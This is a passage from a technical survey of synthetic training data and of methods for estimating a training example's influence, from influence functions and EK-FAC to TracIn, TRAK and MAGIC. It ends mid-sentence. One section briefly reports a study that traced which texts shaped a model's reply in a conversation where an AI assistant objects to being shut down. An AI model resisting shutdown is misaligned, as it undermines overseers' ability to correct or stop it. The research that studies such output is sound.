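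1. Collect reports of software problems together with the code changes that fixed them, and filter out unsuitable pairs.
2. Work out automatically how to install each program and run its tests.
3. Have a language model write code that reads the test results.
4. Find the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, which show whether a new solution works. Tests that pass both times show whether it has broken anything else.

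This gave over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Another method, SWE-smith, starts with working software, inserts a bug that makes some tests fail, and has a model write a bug report. A strong model then tries to fix the bug, and its recorded work becomes training data if the tests pass. *SERA* puts the cost at about $0.52 per recorded attempt with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Installing unfamiliar software is still difficult to automate. *EnvAgent* (2026) tests automated installation on 54 projects. Its specialised system built working environments for 43.5 of them on average, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

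Tests can also accept a wrong solution if they miss the case it gets wrong. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), AI agents wrote the checking code, and further automated audits traced that code's logic and ran candidate solutions. The developers also removed tasks that an existing model could reliably solve. This saves compute, but the remaining tasks are harder, and a given rate of false acceptance does more damage on them.

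### SEAL: rewarding data that helps

In the methods so far, people decide in advance what useful training data looks like. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead reward a model for writing data that improves it. Their method, SEAL, teaches a model the contents of a short passage as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes five alternative lists of statements that follow from it.
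2. For each list, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The program repeats the training and testing three times and averages the accuracy.
4. The program keeps the list that gave the best result.
5. After 50 passages, it fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning lists, so that the model writes more lists like them.

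Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on new passages. They taught it either one passage at a time or 200 together:

| Training data | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
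| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's data was slightly better than data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But a better prompt, which asked the original model to rewrite the passage in several ways, had a similar effect and reached 49.4% without any SEAL training. Two rounds of SEAL with this prompt raised the result to 55.6%. Across the five prompts tested, two rounds added 2.5 to 11.4 points, so the reward helps, though less with some good prompts.

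In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose data transformations and training settings for visual puzzles. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before and 100% for the best human-designed settings. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

Computing rewards in SEAL is slow because each one requires training a model. One round takes 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 small fine-tuning runs, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Each run takes well under a minute because it covers a single passage. Judging pretraining data this way would require a pretraining run for every candidate dataset, the same obstacle that rules out leave-one-out retraining. SEAL also needs a set of questions and answers for every passage it trains on.

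### Successors to SEAL

Two papers replace the retraining step with an estimate that takes less compute. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) rewards the writing model according to each example's estimated influence on the trained model. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trains a model to write questions, and scores each question by having a fixed student answer it and a fixed teacher evaluate the answer. The quality of the data in both depends on how well the estimate predicts the real effect of training.

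Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write its own instructions for producing its training data. Its best accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for SEAL's human-written rewriting prompt. The model's instructions also quickly became similar to each other, so it stopped exploring alternatives.

Later updates can erase what a model learned from earlier ones. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a version of SEAL learned 100 passages one after another and ended with 1.3% accuracy on them. A related method that also rewards the model for remembering earlier passages ended with 20.5%.

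*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) goes beyond training data and has a model write changes to its own parameters. Each change is kept only if it raises the score on a hidden set of questions. Over five generations, that score rose 2.5 points, from 73.95% to 76.45%, but the score on a separate test rose 1.45 points. A somewhat smaller gain on the separate test is expected, because choosing changes by their score on one set of questions favours those that happened to do well on it.

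### Synthetic and web text at equal budgets

A fair comparison keeps the number of training tokens the same. Kang and colleagues did this with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, using unfiltered Common Crawl as the baseline and measuring loss on a range of English texts. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%.

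Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline, DCLM, and measured benchmark scores instead of loss. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.77. The mixtures below are half rephrased text and half high-scoring web pages.

| Format of rephrased text | Rephrased only | Mixture |
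|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat DCLM, but only the mathematical problems beat it without web text. In a separate test of proportions, 60–80% synthetic text worked best, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Most benchmarks consist of questions, and rephrased text often does too, so a model can score higher by getting used to the format. Niklaus and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Text rewritten as tables added almost 19 points on a reading-comprehension test but lowered scores on a test of common sense.

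Both teams found that a larger writing model is not necessarily better. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model produced better training data than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit above 1 billion parameters for most prompts. Variety seems to matter more than completeness. The small model SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions to only 68% of its mathematical problems, while Qwen 3 completed all of them, but models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Of 1,000 texts by Qwen 3, 115 began with the same words, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

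Some developers argue that web text is unnecessary. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on it beat Google's FunctionGemma at using software tools. FunctionGemma is less than half that size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on a 2025 release of SYNTH, and it scored 10.03, well below the model trained on DCLM.

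Comparisons at equal training budgets also leave out the compute used to write the data. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), training and running the writing model took 27% of total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The extra compute can be worthwhile when real text is scarce. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes an experiment in which training repeatedly on a small collection of texts improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on the model's own rephrasings of those texts improved it by 16.6%.

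### Synthetic and human preferences at equal cost

Human and synthetic preference data differ mainly in cost per example. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. They spent the same amount on each kind, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had an AI judge compare the models' answers with reference answers.

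At every budget tested for both, from $100 to $1,000, training on synthetic data worked at least as well as training on human data for helpfulness. However, spending more than a few hundred dollars on synthetic data brought no further improvement, and one model got worse. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models scored higher on helpfulness than they had with any amount of synthetic data, but none did on summarisation.

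Mixing synthetic and human data did not help here, unlike in pretraining. For one model's summaries, the judge preferred the model's answer in 72% of cases after training on synthetic data, 59% after human data and 52–56% after a mixture. The researchers suggest that mixing may dilute the better source. The results depend on the judge, which may favour a model trained on another AI's preferences. The judge agreed with two human raters in 66–78% of cases, and the raters agreed with each other in 80% of cases on helpfulness and 60% on summarisation.

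### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each new model trains on the output of the previous one, the models get worse over several generations. They called this model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

For example, suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease and a model reproduces this rate perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none mentions the disease. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model in the chain.

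This result depends on throwing away the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead keeps the real data and adds each generation's output to it, and finds that collapse no longer occurs. In the example, every model would still have access to the original documents about the disease. Developers usually do something similar, because they keep their archives of web text.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated real and synthetic data can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. If every generation adds as much synthetic text as the original dataset contained, real text makes up a tenth of the total after nine generations.

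The risk of collapse also depends on the type of synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, which takes its content from real documents. Their synthetic textbooks, which rely more on the writing model's own knowledge, often raised the loss in the way theories of collapse predict, especially with small data budgets. They studied only one generation of synthetic data, so their experiments can't rule out slower damage over many generations.

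## How can the effect of one training example be estimated without retraining?

Retraining for every document is impractical, so influence functions estimate a document's effect from a model that is already trained. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017 (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023).

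### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the parameters θ\* that minimise the average loss over *N* examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The derivation asks how θ\* would move if one example *z* counted slightly more.

1. Give *z* a small extra weight ε. The best parameters are now θ(ε), which minimise $J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$ for every small ε.
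3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The result is $H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0$, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*.
4. Solve for the movement of the parameters: $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$.
5. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour *f* to find how the behaviour changes: $\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$.

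Each example has a weight of 1/*N* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*N*:

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The influence of *z*, meaning the behaviour with it minus the behaviour without it, is the same quantity with a minus sign.

The rightmost factor in the product, the training gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, measures how sensitive the loss on the example is to each parameter. An example that the model predicts perfectly has a gradient near zero, so its estimated influence is also near zero.

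The inverse Hessian converts the example's gradient into a change in the parameters. The Hessian measures curvature, or how steeply the loss on the whole dataset rises as the parameters leave the minimum. The parameters move less in directions of high curvature, because moving that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. If an example's gradient is equally large in two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the parameters move 100 times further in the second direction.

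The test gradient $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ describes how much the behaviour depends on each parameter. A large change to some parameters has no effect if the behaviour doesn't depend on them.

### Removing 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10

Let the model be a single number θ, and let the loss on a training point *x* be ½(θ − *x*)². The best θ is the mean of the points, which is 4. The behaviour of interest is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so the Hessian is also 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The predicted effect of removing it is

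$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$$

The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

The prediction is too small because the formula uses the slope at full weight all the way down to zero, but the slope gets steeper as the weight falls. If the 10 has weight *w*, the mean is (6 + 10*w*)/(3 + *w*), and its slope is 24/(3 + *w*)². At full weight, the mean is 4, so the 10 is 6 away from it, and dividing by the total curvature of 4 gives a slope of 1.5. Near zero weight, the mean is close to 2, so the 10 is about 8 away, and dividing by the other three points' curvature of 3 gives a slope of about 2.67.

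A standard correction divides the prediction by one minus the removed example's share of the curvature. Here that share is a quarter, so the corrected prediction is −1.5/0.75, or exactly −2. Park and colleagues start from a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression that contains a similar denominator. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that they later dropped it from their method because it made no difference to the predictions. The correction is tiny in a large dataset, but the error returns when someone uses the uncorrected formula to predict the effect of removing a large part of the data.

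### Why the Hessian is an obstacle

The derivation requires a unique minimum that training reaches, and neural networks usually meet neither condition. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, which leaves some directions with no curvature, and the curvature matrix then has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the minimum, at a point where the curvature in some directions can be negative.

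Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*. *G* is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and so never has negative curvature. The damping term λ adds a little curvature in every direction, which prevents division by zero. The formula now describes a model that learns a little more from *z* while a penalty keeps its parameters and training-set predictions close to their current values. Bae, Ng and colleagues found that influence functions track this kind of local change in neural networks. Grosse and colleagues expect the estimates to miss larger reorganisations inside the model.

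The other difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters, far too many to store. But the formula only needs the product of the inverse with a vector. Researchers compute $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each query (a test behaviour), then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. LiSSA, the traditional algorithm for computing the inverse-vector product, can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient.

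### How EK-FAC approximates the Hessian

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, breaks the matrix into pieces that are small enough to invert. For a layer that turns *M* input numbers into *P* output numbers, it works as follows:

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of *G*. With *MP* weights, the block has (*MP*)² entries.
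2. For one token, the gradient of a weight is the input to that weight multiplied by the gradient at the output it feeds. Treat these two quantities as independent. The block then splits into an *M* × *M* matrix that describes the inputs and a *P* × *P* matrix that describes the output gradients.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both small matrices. Together they define *MP* separate directions in the space of weights.
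4. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction and use it as the curvature there. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. To multiply a vector by the inverse, express it in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and convert it back.

For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the exact block would have 10¹⁶ entries. EK-FAC instead stores 300 million numbers, three times as many as the layer has weights. Finding the eigenvectors is the slowest part, but it only has to happen once per model because the same eigenvectors work for every query.

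The training gradients must still be computed. Doing this for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining itself, and a naive search would repeat the work for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. In the first, they scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which could discard text related in meaning but not in wording. In the second, they compressed the query vectors so that hundreds fit in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all of them.

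### Influential text in larger models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to models with up to about 300 million parameters. That year, Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

One query was a conversation where an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, talks with the crew about to leave it. Another influential passage described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) gives a similar example with a mathematical word problem. The smallest model's top passage merely shared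 the word "clip", while the largest model's explained the reasoning for a similar problem.

Influence across languages was also considerably stronger in larger models. The researchers tested this by translating the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish and measuring how much the translations were influenced by the ten English passages that had mattered most for the original.

Most of the influence came from a small fraction of the training data, but no single passage had enough influence to suggest that the model was reciting it. A passage had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A text that mentions George Washington first and the presidency afterwards would therefore do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was".

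Grosse and colleagues estimated these influences but didn't check whether removing the passages and retraining would change the answers. They tested EK-FAC against the penalised training objective described above. They searched only part of the corpus and calculated influence through only one type of layer, although that type holds most of the parameters. The assistant in the shutdown conversation was a fine-tuned model, but they used pretrained models for the calculations.

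Newer software can handle larger models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used their library, *dattri-LLM*, to run EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 GPUs, compressing each layer's gradients with random projections. The run was a speed test on 512 training sequences, so it shows that the calculation fits on the hardware but not that the estimates are accurate at that size.

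### Tracing gradients with TracIn

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no Hessian. It follows from a single training step. If a step with learning rate η uses example *z*, the parameters move by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, and the loss on a test example falls by approximately

$$\eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta)^\top \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)$$

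If the loss gradients for *z* and the test example point in similar directions, a training step on *z* also lowers the loss on the test example. Adding up these changes in test loss over every step that used *z* gives its total contribution. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that, in the ideal version of this method, the contributions of all training examples add up to the total change in test loss. This version assumes plain gradient descent with one example per step, which is far too slow for real training.

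The practical version saves a few checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and adds up the gradient products at those points only. It assumes that training used each example once between checkpoints. It needs gradients for every example at every checkpoint, and it can miss changes between checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that unusual examples with very large gradients can get inflated scores. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients avoids this but also discards real differences in how strongly examples affect the model.

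The gradient product has a simple interpretation for a single layer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues show that it equals a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} (a_t \cdot a'_s)\,(g_t \cdot g'_s)$$

Here *a* is the input to the layer at a token, *g* is the gradient at the layer's output, and the dash marks the other text. Two texts therefore get a high score if they produce similar inputs to the layer and require similar corrections to its outputs. Texts with similar wording often meet both conditions, but so can texts with different wording if the model represents them similarly.

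TracIn describes what happened in the actual run and doesn't account for how changing one training step would have changed later ones. It therefore assigns credit to the document that taught a fact first, even if a later document would have taught the same fact.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel, the kind of sum that *Datamodels* introduced, needs no gradients. The researcher trains on *m* random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and records the output *f* each time. The scores β are those that best predict the outputs:

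$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{z \in S_i}\beta_z - f(S_i)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_z |\beta_z|$$

The last term is a penalty that pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero. This method requires too many training runs to be practical for large models.

TRAK replaces most of those runs with a linear approximation of the network. Near the final parameters, a small change in a parameter changes the output roughly in proportion to the gradient. The gradient can therefore serve as a list of input features for a much simpler model, logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good leave-one-out formula. TRAK uses it as follows:

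1. Compute the gradient of the network's output for each training example.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it from one number per parameter to *k* numbers. Random projections roughly preserve the similarities between gradients.
3. Stack the short vectors φ into a table Φ and compute

$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

4. Repeat with a handful of independently trained models and average the results.

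*Q* gives more weight to examples on which the model was less sure of the right answer. Like the influence function, the rest of the formula combines a test gradient, an inverse curvature matrix and training gradients. But the matrix to invert is only *k* × *k*, regardless of the size of the model. Park and colleagues report that TRAK can match datamodels on small image and language classifiers while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

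The projection can't be too small, however. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain statistical assumptions, that shrinking a gradient from *d* numbers to *k* multiplies the scores of related examples by about *k*/*d*. The scores of unrelated examples may shrink less, by a factor of $\sqrt{k/d}$. If the projection keeps 1% of the dimensions, the signal becomes about 100 times weaker while the noise may become only 10 times weaker, and at some point related examples can no longer be distinguished from unrelated ones.

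### STRIDE: simulating subsets

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, also fit scores to the effects of subsets, but they simulate those effects inside a single trained model. For each subset, they train a small "steering operator", which reads the model's internal activations and shifts its predictions. The method has the following steps:

1. Assign each training example to a few randomly chosen, overlapping subsets.
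2. Train one operator per subset to improve the model's predictions on that subset. Two further objectives discourage the operator from changing predictions on other text and encourage the effects of different subsets to add up.
3. For a test query, apply each operator in turn and record how much the loss falls.
4. Find a set of scores for individual examples that explains these measurements, with a penalty that keeps most of the scores at zero.

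The last step relies on the same principle as testing blood samples in pools. If exactly one of seven examples matters, and each example is in a different combination of three subsets, the responses of the three subsets identify the one that matters. In their largest setting, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples. According to the theory, the number of measurements should grow with *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of examples and *k* is the number that matter. For *k* = 50 in this setting, that expression is about 617, but the theory does not specify the constant factor that multiplies it.

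The calculation works only if few examples have much influence. Dagli and colleagues found that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of the data, which fits the uneven pattern in Anthropic's models. But a small fraction of a large corpus can still be far more than 50 documents, and this many measurements would be too few to recover them all.

STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100 GPU to score a model with 1.38 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA, which projects gradients. The researchers also examined individual answers from models of up to 32 billion parameters. They describe the operators as imitating models trained on each subset, but STRIDE trains them without using any retrained models. An operator therefore captures how a finished model could adapt to a subset, which may differ from how leaving that subset out would have changed training.

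### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, learn about the curvature by making random changes to the parameters. They start from the trained model and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a restoring force keeps the parameters close to where they began. At each sampled position, they record the loss on every training example and every query. The influence of an example on a behaviour *f* is

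$$-\,\text{Cov}\big(L(z, \theta),\ f(\theta)\big)$$

If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together as the model's parameters change, giving the example more weight in training should lower the loss on the query.

The formula gives the right slope for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Without the restoring force, the sampled values of θ follow a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of ¼. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 10 is −6 × ¼ = −1.5. The influence is therefore 1.5, so removing the 10 should lower the estimate by 1.5. The original influence function gave the same answer using an explicit Hessian. In networks with more complicated loss surfaces, the covariance can also reflect effects that the Hessian does not capture.

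Kreer and colleagues point out that EK-FAC's assumptions cause errors that more data can't remove, whereas sampling errors should shrink with more samples. They acknowledge that sampling from a large network is difficult and that they lack a good theory for choosing the settings. Their estimates were less accurate than EK-FAC's for a small language model and about as accurate for an image classifier.

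Which method is faster depends on how many scores the researcher needs. EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling on the image classifier. Sampling was about 100 times faster for the largest language models in a speed test with only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, because it avoids EK-FAC's initial calculation. But each sample requires the model to process all the examples again. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so scoring a whole pretraining set with the 2,000 samples used in that test would take over 600 times as much compute as one epoch of training.

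The method is more practical for studying small amounts of text in detail. It can calculate the influence of every token on every other token at once. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and the digit "3" to the word "three".

### Following an example through training

The effect of a training step can fade or persist as training continues. Suppose two runs are identical except that their parameters differ by a small amount δ. Their gradients then differ by about *H*δ, so after another step with learning rate η, the difference between them is (*I* − η*H*)δ. Each further step multiplies it again. If training uses *z* at step *k* and ends after *T* steps, the effect of that use on the final parameters is

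$$-\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

where *b* is the number of examples in a batch. Adding up this expression over every step that used *z* gives its total effect. Researchers call this calculation unrolling.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step keeps 90% of the change an example made to the parameters, so only 0.5% remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, each step keeps 99.9%, and 95% remains after 50 steps. Later training therefore overwrites an early example's effect in directions that the rest of the data determines strongly, but not in others. TracIn doesn't account for this decay and counts every step in full.

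Unrolling also doesn't require training to reach a minimum. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies this requirement as a weak point of influence functions. For example, when gradient descent is used to fit the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate reaches only 2.61 after ten steps. The same run with the 10 given no weight reaches 1.08, a change of −1.52. The influence function at the unfinished estimate predicts a change of −1.85, while unrolling predicts −1.36, which is closer. Unrolling is still inexact because it too assumes that the slope stays the same as the weight falls to zero.

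### SOURCE: a few segments of training

Exact unrolling in its simplest form requires the parameters from every training step, so before 2024 nobody had applied it to a network with more than about 300,000 parameters. SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. The long product then becomes a simple function of the curvature. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of *K* steps keeps a fraction $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$ of any earlier change. An example's own gradient during the segment has its effect multiplied by

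$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

When the curvature is high, this is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. When it is low, it is close to η*K*, because the parameters have had limited time to move. Using 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(η*K*) gives a similar curve. The ordinary damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. Researchers otherwise tend to choose the damping λ by trial and error, but here it reflects how long training lasted. For 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, λ would be 0.1.

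SOURCE divides training into segments, so it can distinguish stages such as pretraining and fine-tuning. An influence function assumes that the final model is optimal for the pretraining and fine-tuning data together, even if fine-tuning has erased some of what the model learned earlier. SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature of each checkpoint, so it needs the computation of EK-FAC multiplied by the number of checkpoints. The experiments used six checkpoints and models with up to 120 million parameters. A more recent trajectory method, AdamW-influence, accounts for the way the AdamW optimiser rescales each parameter's steps.

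### MAGIC: differentiating the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the effect of each example's weight on the final output without approximating the curvature. This derivative of the output with respect to the training weights is a metagradient. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the same weights always produce the same model. An algorithm called REPLAY then works backwards through training:

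1. Compute the gradient of the test behaviour with respect to the final parameters.
2. Recover the model and batch from the previous step.
3. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the result.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step, so that it describes how the behaviour depends on the earlier parameters.
5. Repeat until the start of training and add up the contributions.

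Saving every intermediate model would take too much storage, so REPLAY keeps a few and recomputes the rest. In theory, this takes *T* + *T* log *T* training steps for a run of *T* steps. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute at three to five times that of the original run.

MAGIC computes the influence of every training example on one query in a single backward pass, so for one query and a large dataset it takes far less compute than leave-one-out retraining. But each query needs its own pass, and 1,000 queries would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The compute needed for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly changes as the number of queries rises.

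The metagradient is exact, but predictions from it assume a constant slope. For the fully trained mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would again predict that removing 10 changes the mean by −1.5 instead of −2. In realistic tests, MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly and did somewhat worse when more was removed.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a slightly larger change to the data weights has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition and need adjustments. Training normally for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution often helps, but the method can't attribute anything to the data from those steps. The largest model in the experiments was Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original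 ones fixed.

### Sharing one pass among many queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, by Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), reduces the computation needed by combining queries. The effects can be arranged in a table with one row for each query and one column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row per backward pass. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from a weighted sum of the query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the rows. With *B* passes, researchers can measure *B* such sums and use them to estimate all the rows.

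Suppose three training examples have influences of (5, 1, 0) on one query and (5, 0, 1) on another. A single pass on the sum of the two queries returns (10, 1, 1). The multiple of this result closest to each query's influences is (5, 0.5, 0.5). This estimate shows that the first example is important to both queries, but not which of the other two matters to which query. Using more mixtures of the queries would recover more of these differences.

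Finding how much of each mixture belongs to each query takes one additional forward pass through training per mixture. Chen and colleagues offer two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reconstruct the whole table and focuses on the patterns that account for the most influence, so queries with large influence values dominate. SPELL gives each query roughly equal importance, so it better predicts the results of retraining for a typical query.

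For 500 queries on a language model with 92 million parameters, SPELL used 100 backward passes instead of 500. Its LDS was about 0.55, compared with 0.995 for all 500 passes. Using fewer passes therefore greatly reduced accuracy, at least when the budget was a fifth of the number of queries.

### Comparison of the methods

The model sizes below are the largest in the experiments described here. Some come from speed tests or individual examples, without a check on accuracy.

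| Method | Required inputs | Main assumptions | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final model, training gradients | Small changes near the final parameters; layers don't interact | One curvature calculation per model, then one gradient per training example, shared among queries | 110 billion parameters (speed test); 52 billion in Anthropic's study |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints, learning rates | Later steps don't alter an example's effect | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | 110 billion (speed test with one checkpoint) |
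| Datamodels | Models retrained on random subsets | Effects of examples add up | Tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs | About 110 million (BERT-Base) |
| TRAK | A few trained models, projected gradients | The network is roughly linear near its final parameters | One gradient per example for each model | 2 billion (as a comparison for MAGIC) |
| STRIDE | Final model, overlapping subsets | Effects add up; few examples matter | 9.9 hours on one GPU for 1.38 billion parameters | 1.38 billion with a retraining test; 32 billion for individual examples |
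| Bayesian influence function | Final model, losses at sampled parameters | The samples represent the region around the model | One forward pass per example for each of thousands of samples | 2.8 billion |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, training gradients | Gradients and curvature are constant within a segment | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints | 120 million |
| MAGIC | A training run that can be replayed exactly | Training is smooth; changes to the data are small | 3–5 training runs per query | 2 billion (LoRA) |
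| Sketched metadifferentiation | The same as MAGIC | Queries share patterns of influence | One backward and one forward pass per mixture of queries | 92 million |

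## How accurate are estimates of a training example's influence?

### Early tests on small networks

In 2017, Koh and Liang showed that influence functions predicted the effect of retraining well for an image network with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the predictions were also accurate for other networks. They began with the Iris dataset of flower measurements and networks so small that they could compute the exact Hessian. To find the true effect of an example, they removed it and trained the finished model for another 7,500 steps. They compared the predicted and true effects for the most influential sixth of the examples.

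The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, so the Hessian has an inverse. Without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse, and the researchers had to add damping. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also gave worse results. Using the exact Hessian instead of the usual approximation helped only slightly, so the approximation did not cause most of the error in these small networks.

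On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Basu and colleagues found that even the effects measured by retraining were noisy, so errors in the formula's estimates don't fully explain a low correlation there.

### A different question from retraining

In 2022, Bae and colleagues explained much of the mismatch by splitting it into five parts:

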